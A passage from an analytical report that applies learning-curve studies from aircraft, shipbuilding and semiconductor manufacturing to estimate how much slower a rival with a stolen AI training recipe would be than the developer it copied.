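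The Second World War is more informative, because military demand pushed output up very fast and then let it fall. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer used 152 monthly series of labour productivity and the unit costs of more than 500 military products. At Ford, monthly production of the M-20 armoured car peaked in September 1943 and dropped steeply by the following spring, while the hours per vehicle kept falling more or less continuously. The opposite happened with Boeing's B-17, but the researchers say that the B-17 result does not generalise in their data. Real learning therefore does seem to exist. They found an even split between experience and a time trend, so other studies can be corrected by halving the exponent, which turns an 80% curve into one of about 89% and an 85% curve into one of about 92%. The correction is only rough because the right share depends on how fast output grew, and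 they found that the effect of experience varied widely between products.

Even a developer with complete logs might not get a reliable slope from them. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) studied 51 products with a version of Wright's law in which each period's change in cost depends on the change in experience plus a random shock. On the logarithmic scale, the standard error of the exponent is the typical size of the shock divided by the square root of the summed squares of the changes in experience. Over eight runs, that square root is 0.92. If shocks to the length of each run are about 20%, which does not seem extreme for a process with crashes and hardware faults, the standard error is 0.22. One standard error on each side of a fitted exponent of 0.32 would then cover progress ratios from 69% to 93%. The borrowed factory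 averages may well be more accurate than a slope fitted to a leader's own few runs.

### Prices, engineers and missing failures

Companies seldom disclose their costs, so, as Strategos notes, researchers often base learning curves on market prices instead. A price includes a profit margin, which can change during the learning. Suppose a product costs $100 to make and sells for $150. After output doubles, it costs $80 to make, but competitors have arrived and it sells for $96. The cost has followed an 80% curve, while the price has followed a steeper 64% curve. If the maker had started by selling below cost to win customers, the price curve would be too flat instead.

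Hirschmann reports that the price of Ford's Model T fell from $950 in 1910 to $270 in 1926, by which time Ford had made 15 million cars. After correcting for inflation, he draws a line through the two points and gets a slope of 86%. But Henry Ford wrote that the company first cut the price to a level where it expected to sell more cars, then forced its costs down to match. If so, the lower price helped cause the cumulative output plotted on the other axis. Two points also can't show whether the data follow a power law.

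Ford's policy points to another difficulty. Much of the improvement came from people whose job was to find it. Hirschmann describes a new machine that at first produced less than half its rated output and reached the rating in about four weeks. Its owners were about to move on, but a consultant persuaded them to keep engineers assigned to it, and within four months it was producing three times the rated amount. The cracking units are an even clearer case, because by 1955 a new unit needed a third of the steel that the 1942 design would have needed for the same capacity. Hirschmann therefore concludes that better designs contributed far more than better building methods. In the chemical industry, according to a study that Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer review, costs followed experience most closely for the products on which the company had run research projects to improve the process.

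A thief gets improvements of this kind along with the drawings or the code, so a slope that includes them overstates the value of practice. An analyst can correct for this by using a flatter curve or a higher transferred share s, but using both for the same improvements would correct for them twice.

Careful preparation flattens the curve too. According to a Boeing study cited by Colasuonno, a factory with thorough planning and tooling makes its first unit faster and then has less left to improve. Earlier work on similar products has a comparable effect. To account for it, the Stanford Research Institute proposed adding a constant B, the number of units the earlier work is worth, to the unit number. With B at 4 and an underlying 80% curve, the second unit takes 94% as long as the first, compared with 80% on a plain curve. Colasuonno reports that many writers claimed the formula was widely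 used, but one said the institute had dropped it because B was hard to estimate. The formula describes competent engineers working on an unfamiliar recipe better than a plain power law does.

A company whose costs stayed flat has little reason to publish a graph of them, and a researcher who finds no pattern has less to write about. This publication bias would make the average slope too steep, though it is hard to know by how much. Dutton and Thomas's ratios above 100% show that some failures did get published. Companies may also keep their data private. When Colasuonno asked aircraft manufacturers how they used their curves, they treated the details as proprietary. Nagy and colleagues used all the data they could find but needed at least ten unbroken years for each technology, which excludes products that their makers soon gave up.

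The popularity of the 80% curve may have helped produce 80% curves. Aircraft companies scheduled their production by it, and Hirschmann mentions one that fired foremen who did not achieve the expected improvement. He also cites studies in which progress stopped once workers reached the time planners had estimated for the job. *The History of Progress Functions as a Managerial Technology* (Dutton, Thomas and Butler, 2012; first printed in 1984) found that applied researchers often ignored the conditions that the leading theoretical studies had attached to the method. *The experience curve from the economist's perspective* (Hall and Howell, 1985) examined the evidence for a common slope and how output and average cost could be spuriously correlated.

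### A range for training runs

For the part of a training run that staff can shorten, a range of 80% to 95% seems defensible, with 90% as a central value. The 80% end is the classic airframe figure with no correction for outside progress, and the central value is close to that figure after the wartime correction. The same correction raises Ghemawat's 85% average to 92%, and a further allowance for publication bias and for engineering that ended up in the code raises it to about 95%. Some curves are steeper, such as the 76% for replacing parts, but halving that exponent gives 87%, well inside the range.

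These are the first-run delays in the eight-run example for a rival that gains no experience from the recipe:

| Progress ratio | Staff can shorten all 100 days | Staff can shorten 40 of the 100 days |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 95 days | 38 days |
| 85% | 63 days | 25 days |
| 90% | 37 days | 15 days |
| 95% | 17 days | 7 days |

The uncertainty in the slope alone changes the delay by a factor of nearly six. A transferred share of 0.3 would reduce the second column to between 3 and 14 days. With the flattest slope, the estimated delay is so short that one serious hardware fault could hide it.

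If staff can shorten the whole run, the parity delay falls only from 944 days on an 80% learning curve to about 750 days on a 95% curve, because it depends mainly on the number of runs.

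## How much experience passes between firms and between hardware generations

A rival's delay depends almost as much on the transferred share s as on the slope of the curve. On the 80% curve in the eight-run example, the first-run delay is 57 days if s is 0.14, 36 days if it is 0.3 and 15 days if it is 0.6. The 0.3 comes from Irwin and Klenow's study of memory-chip makers and may not apply to a theft. The delay formula also treats experience as permanent, but staff leave and hardware changes, so some of what the leader learned may no longer help it on the day of the theft.

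### What memory-chip makers learned from one another

Irwin and Klenow studied whether a chip maker's production experience stays inside the firm or passes to competitors. They had quarterly shipments from 1974 to 1992 for 32 firms and seven generations of DRAM, the standard memory chip in computers, from the 4K chip (about four thousand bits) to the 16M (about sixteen million). Learning in this industry mostly raises yield, the share of finished chips that work. As much as 90% of output may be defective early in a chip's production, and with experience that share can fall below 10%.

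They had no data on firms' costs, so they inferred them from the market price and each firm's market share. In the model of competition they used, a firm with a larger share must have lower costs. With their assumption about how strongly buyers respond to price, a firm with 20% of the market has costs equal to 89% of the price, and a firm with 5% has costs equal to 97%. (These costs are net of the future savings a firm expects from the extra practice.) They then related costs to this measure of experience:

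E = own output + α × (other output in the firm's country) + γ × (output in the rest of the world)

Firms learn only from their own production if α and γ are both zero, and as much from a competitor's chip as from one of their own if both are one. The estimates averaged 0.28 for α and 0.32 for γ, with an average learning rate of 20%. Firms learned about as much from a foreign competitor's chip as from a domestic competitor's.

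A firm therefore learned about three times as much from making a chip itself as from a competitor making one. But its competitors together made far more chips. On average, 18 firms produced each type, and if they had all produced equal amounts, the other 17 would have contributed about five times as much to a firm's experience as its own production did.

The averages are less certain than they look. The two coefficients fell to 0.19 and 0.23 when Irwin and Klenow assumed that buyers respond less to price, and rose to 0.35 and 0.40 when they assumed a stronger response. In the eight-run example, the lowest and highest of these values give delays of 49 and 27 days. The estimates for individual chips range from 0.13 to 0.47. Adding a time trend left the averages slightly below 0.3, but for the 1M chip it reduced the learning rate to 1.3% and both coefficients to zero. Another estimation method,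 which required weaker assumptions about how costs fall, gave coefficients above two for the 256K chip, with errors too large for the estimates to be informative.

### What a thief gets and a competitor doesn't

Irwin and Klenow say their results don't show how knowledge passed between firms. It may have moved through engineers changing jobs, joint ventures, or engineers at different firms trading advice. They collected data on joint production ventures, but the results were too imprecise to show whether partners learned more from each other than from other firms.

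The closest thing to a transferred recipe in their account is from Japan, where the state-owned telephone company NTT gave other Japanese firms its designs and production technology for the 64K and 256K chips in the 1970s and early 1980s. If written technology carries a lot of experience, Japanese firms should have learned more from one another than firms elsewhere did, but the data also could not settle whether they had.

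The 0.3 figure measures how much experience passes between firms in ordinary commerce. A stolen recipe probably conveys more of the method, because competitors seldom get each other's complete code and exact settings. It conveys less of the practice, because no engineer comes with it and the thief can't ask the developer for help. Irwin and Klenow quote an older study of the industry by John Tilton, who wrote that much of what a firm learns either applies only to one operation or can move to another plant only with technical help from the firm that has the know-how.

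A theft also transfers knowledge only once, while the chip makers learned from each other quarter after quarter. If AI developers leak knowledge in similar ways, through hiring, publications and shared suppliers, a rival already has some of the leader's experience before it steals anything.

A lot of shared experience leaking from third parties also makes both the lead and the theft worth less. Suppose other developers have completed twenty large runs, each worth 0.3 of a run to anyone else. The leader and the rival both gain six runs, so the leader starts its next run at position 14 on the curve and the rival at 7. The leader then has twice the rival's experience instead of eight times as much, and the delay on a 100-day run falls from 95 days to 25 before any theft. Stealing the recipe, at s = 0.3, would reduce the delay further to 15 days.

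Irwin and Klenow also tried multiplying the sources of experience instead of adding them, which gives each source a separate learning curve. This model resembles a stolen recipe that lowers a rival's starting time more than one that replaces the rival's early runs. Their main tests gave the same results either way, so their data are little help in choosing between these two models of a theft.

### Knowledge lost inside one company

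Hatch and Mowery (1998), in *Process Innovation and Learning by Doing in Semiconductor Manufacturing*, found that when a chip company develops a manufacturing process in one building and moves it to another, some of what the developers learned doesn't carry over because it is specific to the place where they learned it. This happens even though the company has advantages that a thief lacks, since it owns the documents, employs the people who wrote them and wants the transfer to succeed.

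They found that new processes performed better when the company had a dedicated development facility, when it was close to the factory, and when the two sites had duplicate equipment. A rival with a stolen recipe is cut off from the original developer's site, but it may be able to buy the same equipment. The assumption of comparable chips therefore matters more than it first appeared. A cluster with equal computing power but different chips, networking or cooling would be "comparable" in a loose sense, but the recipe would probably transfer less well to it.

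Good communication between sites seems to reduce the loss. Irwin and Klenow quote IBM engineers as saying that a yield improvement at one plant spread very quickly to the others. Staff at the plants in Sindelfingen, Germany, and Burlington, Vermont, periodically reviewed what was ruining 64K chips at each site and compared the measurements in detail. This is IBM's own account of its success, and it involves a continuing exchange between people with access to both production lines. The stolen files might include the leader's measurements, but the rival can't ask the leader's engineers to explain why its own measurements differ.

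Hatch and Mowery also argue that the learning curve in chip making comes more from deliberate work to raise yields than from production volume itself. Hirschmann made a similar argument about refineries. A thief can copy whatever part of the yield work ends up in process settings.

### A lower estimate from chip foundries

More recent data give a smaller figure for leakage between firms. In *Industrial Policy in the Global Semiconductor Sector*, Goldberg, Juhász and colleagues (2026) studied foundries, which are factories that make chips to other companies' designs. They used 17,089 survey responses in which chip designers reported the prices they paid between 2004 and 2019. The survey recorded each foundry's country but not its name, so Goldberg and colleagues treated each country as a single producer. This is roughly right for Taiwan, where TSMC dominates.

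They fitted three versions of a learning curve, each with a broader definition of experience:

| What a foundry can learn from | Learning rate |
|---|---|
| Its own output of the same chip technology | 4.5% |
| Its own output of all technologies | 12.4% |
| Its own output, and foreign output of the same technology | 22.3% |

In the broadest version, a wafer made abroad adds 0.14 times as much to a foundry's experience as one the foundry makes itself. A wafer the foundry made with a different technology adds 0.18 times as much.

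The learning rate rises so much because prices moved differently in leading and following countries. In the countries that introduced a new technology, mainly Taiwan and Japan, prices started high and fell fast. In countries that followed, such as China, prices started lower and fell slowly. In a model without leakage, the slow decline looks like slow learning. If the model lets followers learn from the leaders, they enter with some experience, which explains both the low entry price and the slow decline.

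This bears directly on a theft, because a follower's entry price corresponds to a rival's first training run. However, government subsidies for early production might have lowered that price. Goldberg and colleagues can't rule this out for China, although they found the same pattern in the other follower countries. The 0.14 also includes improvements in machines that every foundry buys from the same suppliers, which they concede may be general learning rather than learning by doing. A rival with comparable hardware would get such improvements without stealing anything, so the part that reflects the leader's own practice may be smaller than 0.14.

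An analyst has to take the slope and the transferred share from the same model. The eight-run example gives a delay of 15 days with the narrowest version's slope and no leakage, and 66 days with the broadest version's slope and s at 0.14. Combining the narrowest version's flat slope with the broadest version's leakage would give 10 days, which is too short because the slope is flat only when the model ignores leakage.

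Goldberg and colleagues think that much of the knowledge crossed borders because firms chose to share it through licences, joint research and foreign investment. They found no country outside the United States that had built a chip industry without substantial foreign technology. They suggest that China has struggled to reach the frontier, despite policies similar to those of its neighbours, because it has had poorer access to willing foreign partners. If cooperation was that important, a spillover coefficient from this industry could overstate how much a rival would learn from stolen files alone. But stolen files may be much more complete than anything a licence covers, so the coefficient could also understate it.

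### How fast organisations forget

An estimate should also discount the leader's experience if its staff have forgotten some of it. Benkard (2000), in *Learning and Forgetting*, studied such forgetting using labour records for the Lockheed L-1011 TriStar airliner. Forgetting is hard to detect in military production because output is usually steady. Benkard points out that the same data might fit either a 20% learning rate or a 25% rate combined with 5% forgetting. Lockheed built 250 L-1011s between 1970 and 1984, and its output varied between 4 and 42 aircraft a year, which made learning and forgetting easier to separate.

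At first the programme followed an ordinary learning curve. The 112th aircraft, in the fifth year, took 226,000 hours of direct labour, about a sixth of what the first had taken. Then the hours rose, peaking with the 181st aircraft in March 1980. Benkard considered several explanations for the rise. If Lockheed had been keeping idle workers on the payroll, hours per aircraft should have peaked when output was lowest, but they peaked when output was high. A strike in late 1977 came when Lockheed was building few aircraft, and adding it to the model did not explain the rise.

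The explanation that fitted was forgetting. Benkard used this rule for experience, which Argote, Beckman and Epple had introduced in their shipyard research:

experience this month = δ × experience last month + aircraft built last month

The retention factor δ is the share of experience that survives each month. A value of one gives the usual learning curve. Benkard estimated δ at 0.96, so after a year the company keeps about 61% of its initial experience. The usual curve left about 45% of the variation in labour hours unexplained, and adding forgetting reduced that to about 9%.

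Lockheed could "forget" even if no individual worker forgot anything. It laid off workers when orders fell and often couldn't rehire the same people later. Its union contract also let senior workers take better jobs that opened up and displace junior workers during layoffs, so one vacancy could lead to as many as ten job changes. Some tasks also came up so rarely that individual workers may well have become rusty.

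American wartime shipyards at first seemed to lose experience much faster. Argote, Beckman and Epple (1990) concluded in *The Persistence and Transfer of Learning in Industrial Settings* that knowledge gained through production depreciates rapidly and that cumulative output greatly overstates how much of it lasts. *The Organisational Forgetting Curve*, an essay quoting the complexity researcher César Hidalgo, puts their estimated loss at 15 to 25% a month. At that rate, a yard that stopped building ships would have 3% to 14% of its experience left after a year.

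Thompson (2007), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?*, found much lower rates than these after going back to primary records in the US National Archives and allowing for differences in what the yards were building. He concluded that the true rate may well be zero, though Hidalgo's summary gives his range as 3 to 6% a month. Even the learning at these yards is open to dispute. Thompson (1997), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?*, linked the productivity gains at one large yard to more capital and to lower quality, including ships that developed dangerous fractures. A monthly loss of zero to 6% therefore seems reasonable, and that range includes Benkard's 4% for aircraft.

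Forgetting may be even slower in AI training. Benkard doubted that it matters in every industry where firms learn, and noted that researchers had found it only in aircraft, ships and service franchises. All three depend heavily on labour and individual skill, and have high staff turnover. In industries such as chemicals and chips, he wrote, learning comes mainly from engineers who fine-tune the process. Their changes stay in the settings after they leave. AI training is similarly capital-intensive, but a large run may depend on a small team, so a few departures could remove a lot of experience at once.

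### Forgetting in the delay formula

It makes sense to apply forgetting only to the part of the leader's experience that nobody wrote down, because a document doesn't fade. The leader has its own recipe, after all, so it keeps whatever experience the recipe contains. If a₁, a₂ and so on are the numbers of months since each of its completed runs ended, the leader's useful experience is

EL = 1 + s(N − 1) + (1 − s) × (δ^a₁ + δ^a₂ + …)

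The rival's starting position is still E0 = 1 + s(N − 1), and the first-run delay becomes

First-run delay = T(N) × [(EL/E0)^b − 1]

With δ = 1, nothing fades, EL equals N and the formula is the same as before.

Suppose the leader has finished one run every six months, the last of them on the day of the theft, and its current run takes 100 days. On the 80% curve the delays are:

| Experience lost per month | Leader's useful experience if s = 0 | Delay, s = 0 | Delay, s = 0.3 |
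|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.0 runs | 95 days | 36 days |
| 4% | 4.8 runs | 65 days | 22 days |
| 15% | 2.6 runs | 36 days | 10 days |
| 25% | 2.2 runs | 29 days | 8 days |

At Benkard's forgetting rate of 4%, the delay is about a third shorter. The leader's useful experience also never exceeds 5.6 runs, however many it has done at this pace, because eventually what it learns from each new run only replaces what it has forgotten. The delay for a rival with s = 0 therefore can't exceed 74 days, whereas it has no limit when nobody forgets.

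But these reductions assume that the slope stays at 80%, which is doubtful. If a company forgot some of what it learned and its costs still fell, it must have learned more from each unit than the usual curve suggests. In Benkard's full data, the usual curve gave a learning rate of 18%, while a model with forgetting gave about 36%. Taking both numbers from the forgetting model would give a delay of 168 days in the eight-run example, about twice the 83 days from the usual curve.

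The same problem arises if the analyst knows how long the leader's first run took. If that run took 195 days and the current one takes 100, a rival without the recipe is 95 days slower, however much the leader has forgotten. Assuming a 4% monthly loss of experience then gives a slope of about 74% but leaves the delay at 95 days. Allowing for forgetting shortens the estimated delay only if the slope comes from a study that already allowed for it, or from an industry where there was none. Most published factory ratios come from neither, so the reductions in the table are probably too large.

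### When the hardware changes

Experience can also lose value when the equipment changes. Every few years, AI developers replace their accelerators, the specialised chips that do the training, and often change the networks and cooling too. For example, Nvidia's rack-scale systems connect 72 accelerators in one liquid-cooled cabinet, whereas a typical server of the previous generation held eight. Staff who could recognise a failing part in the old servers have to learn to recognise a coolant leak or a fault in the new network.

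Nobody appears to have published a measurement of how much experience carries over between AI clusters, so the best evidence again comes from factories. Irwin and Klenow estimated how much experience with one generation of memory chip helped in making the next, and found an effect large enough to matter in only two of seven cases. Making one 4K chip added as much experience for 16K production as making 0.36 of a 16K chip, and the figure from 256K to 1M chips was 0.13. For most of the others the estimate was close to zero. One reason could be that improving the photomasks, the patterns that print the circuit on the chip, often raises the yield, and each set works for only one product.

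When the industry moved from 16K to 64K memory chips, seven firms entered the market and five left. At the next change of generation, four entered and three left. The newcomers had never produced memory chips, and Irwin and Klenow regard their success as consistent with weak carry-over of experience between generations.

The figure for the L-1011 is much higher. From 1978 Lockheed also built a version with a shorter fuselage, two fewer doors and a different cargo compartment. Benkard estimated that, as experience for building one version, an aircraft of the other counted as about 0.7 of an aircraft. Even with this modest redesign, the first of the shorter aircraft needed about 25% more labour than another of the old type would have. Benkard treats 0.7 as an upper limit for the carry-over of experience between different aircraft programmes. The foundries' figure of 0.18 between technologies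 falls between the figures for the aircraft and for most of the memory chips.

A new generation of accelerators is surely a bigger change than a shorter fuselage, but it isn't easy to compare with a new memory chip either. Irwin and Klenow call some carry-over negligible because a firm soon makes so many new chips that its experience with the old ones hardly matters. An AI developer never does that many training runs. Even at the weak rate, where each old run is worth 0.13 of a new one, seven old runs are worth nearly one new run, which is a considerable head start for a team with no runs on the new hardware.

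To see the effect on the delay, suppose the leader has finished seven runs on old hardware and both sides now move to the same new system. To isolate experience, assume that the new chips would do the arithmetic no faster, so that a first run by a team with no experience still takes 195 days. If a share θ of all experience carries over, including what the recipe contains, the 80% curve gives:

| Carry-over θ | Leader's next run | Delay, s = 0 | Delay, s = 0.3 |
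|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 100 days | 95 days | 36 days |
| 0.7 | 110 days | 85 days | 36 days |
| 0.3 | 136 days | 60 days | 31 days |
| 0 | 195 days | 0 days | 0 days |

A change of hardware helps a rival that has gained nothing from the recipe, because the leader loses experience and the rival has none to lose. With s at 0.3, the change makes little difference unless almost no experience carries over to the new machines. The leader slows down, but the rival slows down by a similar amount because the recipe describes how to train on the old machines.

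New hardware may not wipe out the leader's advantage, because much of what a team knows has little to do with a particular chip. The team still needs a scheduler, the software that assigns jobs to machines and restarts them after a failure, and tools that watch thousands of components for signs of trouble. An engineer who has learned to suspect a single slow machine before blaming the training code will presumably do the same on a new cluster. Some knowledge also carries over in chip factories. Goldberg and colleagues mention that TSMC's experience with older chips made it easier to produce its most advanced ones.

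The reply is persuasive about the knowledge itself, but schedulers and monitoring tools are software. If the thief copied them with the rest of the training code, both sides can still use them on the new hardware, so they don't preserve the leader's advantage. The habits of diagnosing problems stay with the leader's staff. The size of the remaining delay therefore depends on whether written knowledge or practical skill carries over better to the new hardware.

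Written experience and practical skill can carry over at different rates. Much of the stolen code might be low-level work tuned to the old chips, so that only 30% of the written experience carries over, while 90% of the practical skill does. With s still at 0.3, the delay then rises from 36 days to 57, so the hardware change protects the leader. If 90% of the written experience carries over and only 30% of the skill, the delay falls to 17 days. Choices about data and model design should survive a change of chips quite well, but code that moves data around a particular chip or network should not. A recipe contains both, in proportions that probably differ between developers.

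An analyst should also be careful about applying forgetting and hardware change together. When Benkard allowed for incomplete carry-over between the two versions of the L-1011, his estimate of the share of experience that survived each month rose from 0.952 to 0.960. It rose because the new version arrived at about the time forgetting was pushing labor hours up. The carry-over estimate was also the least stable number in his results, even though he had data on 238 aircraft, including many of both versions from the same production line. A developer that changes its cluster every few years and loses staff in the same period would have only a handful of training runs with which to separate the two effects.

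Changing hardware may also slow the leader's other work. Hatch and Mowery found that new processes in chip factories disrupted existing ones, because fixing the new processes drew scarce engineers away. A developer that brings up a new cluster while still training on the old one could face the same shortage and be slower on both for a while. A rival with no old cluster would avoid that disruption, but it would have fewer experienced engineers to assign to the new one.

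## Counting training runs as units of experience

The eight-run example treats each large training run as one unit of experience, just as each aircraft is one unit in Wright's law. But AI developers also do hundreds of small test runs, and their large runs differ enormously in size. An analyst could measure experience by the number of final runs behind released models, the number of runs above some size, the number of test runs, or the total computation used.

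The choice of unit doesn't always matter, because the delay formula uses only the ratio between the leader's experience and the rival's. If both sides do 125 test runs for every large one, a leader on its eighth large run has eight times the experience of a rival on its first, and the delay is 95 days whichever kind of run the analyst counts. The choice does affect the estimate when the count in one unit grows faster than in another, as happens in AI training.

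### Final runs and runs above a threshold

By mid-2025 Epoch AI had identified 33 publicly known models that it estimated took at least 10²⁵ FLOP to train. (FLOP are floating-point operations, single steps of arithmetic, and GPT-4 took about twice that many.) The list gives these counts for three developers, with the first-run delay on a 100-day run for a rival with no experience, on an 80% curve:

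| Developer | Models on the list | Delay | Language models that may have had their own run | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 8 | 95 days | 5 | 68 days |
| Google | 6 | 78 days | 4 | 56 days |
| Anthropic | 5 | 68 days | 5 | 68 days |

The smaller counts leave out video models, as well as o1 and o3, which OpenAI probably made by training an existing model further. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) similarly counts DeepSeek's V3 and R1 as one model because DeepSeek built R1 from V3.

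Even the smaller counts are uncertain, because developers disclose little about which models began with a fresh run and almost nothing about runs they abandoned. Epoch AI found another 22 models that might exceed the threshold. When a developer published no details, Epoch AI often estimated the computation from test scores. It checked this method on models with known totals, and the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Staff may also have learned more from an abandoned run than from a smooth one.

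Large runs are few because each one uses so many chips. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports an estimate that OpenAI had about 500,000 chips at the start of 2025, and that a run of 10²⁷ FLOP would have needed at least 200,000 of them. Large runs have also been getting longer. Across 38 leading language models since 2020, Epoch AI found that training time grew about 1.4-fold a year. It expects runs to stop lengthening near nine months, because beyond that developers would gain more by waiting for better chips and methods. A developer doing nine-month runs back to back completes only four in three years.

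This growth makes the raw length of a run useless for fitting a learning curve. GPT-4 took 90 to 100 days, and Epoch AI puts GPT-4.5 at 90 to 165 days. Taking a middle value for each and counting GPT-4.5 as OpenAI's fourth language model on the list gives a progress ratio of 113%. That would mean OpenAI got slower with practice, when in fact it had chosen to do a much larger run. A usable curve has to track something like the time wasted per day of useful training.

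Another problem with a fixed threshold is that runs of a given size keep getting easier. Lee (2025) calculated in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* that one Microsoft site could do 23 runs as large as GPT-4's every month. In two weeks, a developer with that site could complete more such runs than the list shows for OpenAI, but its staff would surely learn less from them than OpenAI's staff learned from theirs.

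The threshold could instead move with the largest run. Epoch AI's projections treat a model as near the frontier if it used more than 10% of the computation of the largest one. By that rule, xAI's Grok-2 stopped counting once the company had trained Grok-3, which used about 15 times as much computation. xAI would still have had only one unit of experience after completing its largest run yet.

### Test runs and the people who do them

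Tülu 3 is an openly published recipe for the later stages of training. Interconnects' *Managing frontier model training organizations (or teams)* reports that the team behind it evaluated about 1,000 saved models in four to five months, hundreds of them from its own experiments. About 80% of the experiments used the smallest model and finished within a day. Only a handful used the largest, and each of those took 256 chips and several days.

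A rival can repeat small test runs quickly, but developers probably learn little from them about keeping thousands of chips working for months. They mainly learn which data and settings to use, and those findings go into the recipe. Experience from small tests should therefore have a high transferred share in the delay formula.

Large rehearsals could change the estimate. *GPT 4.5*, a set of notes on a conversation with the OpenAI engineers who trained that model, quotes one of them saying they first did "a number of very large de-risking runs." OpenAI has not published how many. If a leader did two rehearsals for every final run and the rival did none, the leader would have 24 times the rival's experience instead of eight times, and the delay would rise from 95 days to 178. But the rival might still get a model sooner by skipping the rehearsals, because it would save the time they take.

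Experience can also reduce the number of people a run needs. According to Windows Central's *Sam Altman says OpenAI is no longer "compute-constrained"*, GPT-4 took hundreds of people and almost all of OpenAI's effort, while an engineer on GPT-4.5 thought five to ten people could now rebuild it. On an 80% learning curve, that fall of at least twentyfold would take about 11,000 runs, and OpenAI had done only a handful of large ones. Most of the fall must therefore have come from finished research and better software, which a thief could copy. According to Interconnects, two to four engineers could likewise apply the Tülu approach, which had more than 20 authors.

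### Cumulative compute

Total computation, usually called compute, seems a natural measure because it gives a large run more weight than a small one. It also makes the leader's history nearly worthless. Epoch AI finds that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If a developer does one run a year and each uses five times the compute of the one before, its total, measured in units of the latest run, is

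1 + 1/5 + 1/25 + … = 1.25

The latest run therefore used 80% of all the compute the developer has spent on such runs. A rival that completes one run of the same size has 80% of the leader's experience, and on an 80% learning curve it is slower by a factor of 1.25^0.322, or 1.07. On a 100-day run, that is a delay of 7 days instead of 95.

Lafond and colleagues use a rule that gives the same total. To estimate what an industry made before its records begin, they divide the first recorded year's output by the yearly growth rate. At fivefold growth, a rate of 400%, the missing output equals a quarter of that first year's output. At 11% growth, it would equal about nine years' output at the first year's level. An analyst can therefore ignore a developer's early models when counting compute, but can't safely do so when counting runs.

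The 7-day figure depends on counting the run in progress as experience, as the delay formula does when it puts the first run at unit 1. Lafond and colleagues count only output from earlier periods. By their convention, the leader starts its latest run with experience worth a quarter of that run. A rival whose only earlier model took a twenty-fifth of the compute starts with 0.04 of a run, which makes it 80% slower than the leader. If the rival has no earlier model, its experience is zero and the power law gives no finite answer. It is safer to read the 7% as the rival's handicap after its first full-size run.

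Actual runs have not grown fivefold each time. Epoch AI lists compute estimates for four OpenAI language models, from GPT-4 at 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP to GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10²⁵. By these estimates, GPT-4.5 accounts for only 44% of the four models' total compute, and the rival is 30% slower. The GPT-4.5 estimate is based on test scores and looks low. Epoch AI's separate estimate of the cluster and the run's length implies between 1.1 and 4.9 × 10²⁶ FLOP if the chips ran at 35% of their peak speed. *GPT 4.5* also quotes OpenAI's chief system architect, Amin Tootoonchian, as saying that the team aimed for a tenfold jump. If GPT-4.5 used ten times as much compute as GPT-4, it accounts for 72% of the total and the rival is 11% slower.

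A developer can also choose a smaller run. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that OpenAI did this with GPT-5 and put more effort into the later stages of training. If a leader whose runs had been growing fivefold made its next run only a fifth as large as the last, measuring experience in compute would imply that a rival copying the new run would be 89% slower. It makes little sense for the rival's handicap to rise because the task has become smaller.

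The estimate also depends on whose compute the analyst counts. Denain and Wu (2026) estimate in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that final runs took 9.6% of R&D compute spending at OpenAI, 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax. The rest went on experiments, artificial training data and unreleased models. They suggest that a company behind the frontier should need fewer experiments because it can learn what works from the leaders. MiniMax's higher share fits this but Z.ai's doesn't, and Denain and Wu draw no firm conclusion from three companies.

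The choice of unit changes the delay more than any plausible change in the slope does. The leader below is on its eighth final run, each five times as large as the last, and the latest takes 100 days. The rival gains nothing from the recipe, and every row uses an 80% curve:

| Unit of experience | Leader's experience divided by the rival's | First-run delay |
|---|---|---|
| Final runs | 8 | 95 days |
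| Runs above a threshold that only the latest three exceed | 3 | 42 days |
| Test runs, if the leader has done 1,000 and the rival 100 | 10 | 110 days |
| Compute in final runs | 1.25 | 7 days |
| All research compute, if final runs are 10% of it and the rival does no experiments | 12.5 | 125 days |

Using the same 80% in every row is a mistake, because the ratio depends on the unit of experience. An 80% ratio per doubling of runs brings the leader from 195 days to 100 over eight runs. Cumulative compute grows almost 100,000-fold over those runs, so the same history gives a ratio of 96% per doubling of compute, which makes the delay about one day. An analyst who switches units has to refit the slope. No factory study measured its slope in compute, so an analyst who uses compute can't borrow a slope from those studies.

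### Does overhead fall by 40% per run?

Outsiders can check whether an 80% learning curve in compute holds. If compute grows fivefold with each run, the time that practice can shorten should fall by about 40% per run, since 5^(−0.322) is about 0.60. A fall that large should be easy to see over a few runs.

The nearest thing to a public record is goodput, the share of a run's elapsed time spent on training that the developer keeps. The rest is overhead, such as time lost to crashes and restarts. In *Gemini* (2023), Google reports that goodput for its largest training job rose from 85% to 97%, so overhead fell by 80%, from 15% to 3%. That is about as much as the curve predicts for three runs. Google attributes the improvement to a method of recovering from failures that is faster than reloading weights periodically saved to storage. Because this is a design change, a thief who had the code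 would get it immediately.

The improvement did not continue. *Gemini 2.5* (2025) reports that Google's chips spent 93.4% of the time computing, which leaves an overhead of 6.6%. Epoch AI lists two Gemini models between the two reports, so three more runs, each cutting overhead by 40%, should have brought it from 3% down to about 0.6%. The two measures differ because time spent computing can include work that a crash later destroys, but counting that work as overhead would raise the newer figure further.

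An analyst can get very different slopes from these three numbers, depending on which ones are compared and how runs are counted. Overhead fell by 80% from the first to the second, then more than doubled by the third. The overall fall was 56%. That is 34% for each published step, close to the predicted 40%, but only 19% per run when spread over four runs to include the models in between.

Overhead can also fall sharply during a run. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a job whose engineers collected fixes as they went and applied them together in a planned relaunch for the last 20% of the steps. Goodput rose from 73.2% to 92.3%, so overhead fell by 71% without the team completing another run. Two shorter jobs in the same report had goodput of only 81.3% and 86.1%. Similarly, the expected finish on the GPT-4.5 engineers' status tracker was at first something like two years away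 and came closer as they fixed problems.

If staff learn this much during a run, the formula overestimates the first-run delay. It assumes the rival works at one speed throughout its first run, but the rival might be slow for a month and then nearly as fast as the leader. Counting failures instead of runs would capture this change in speed better.

### What five runs can show

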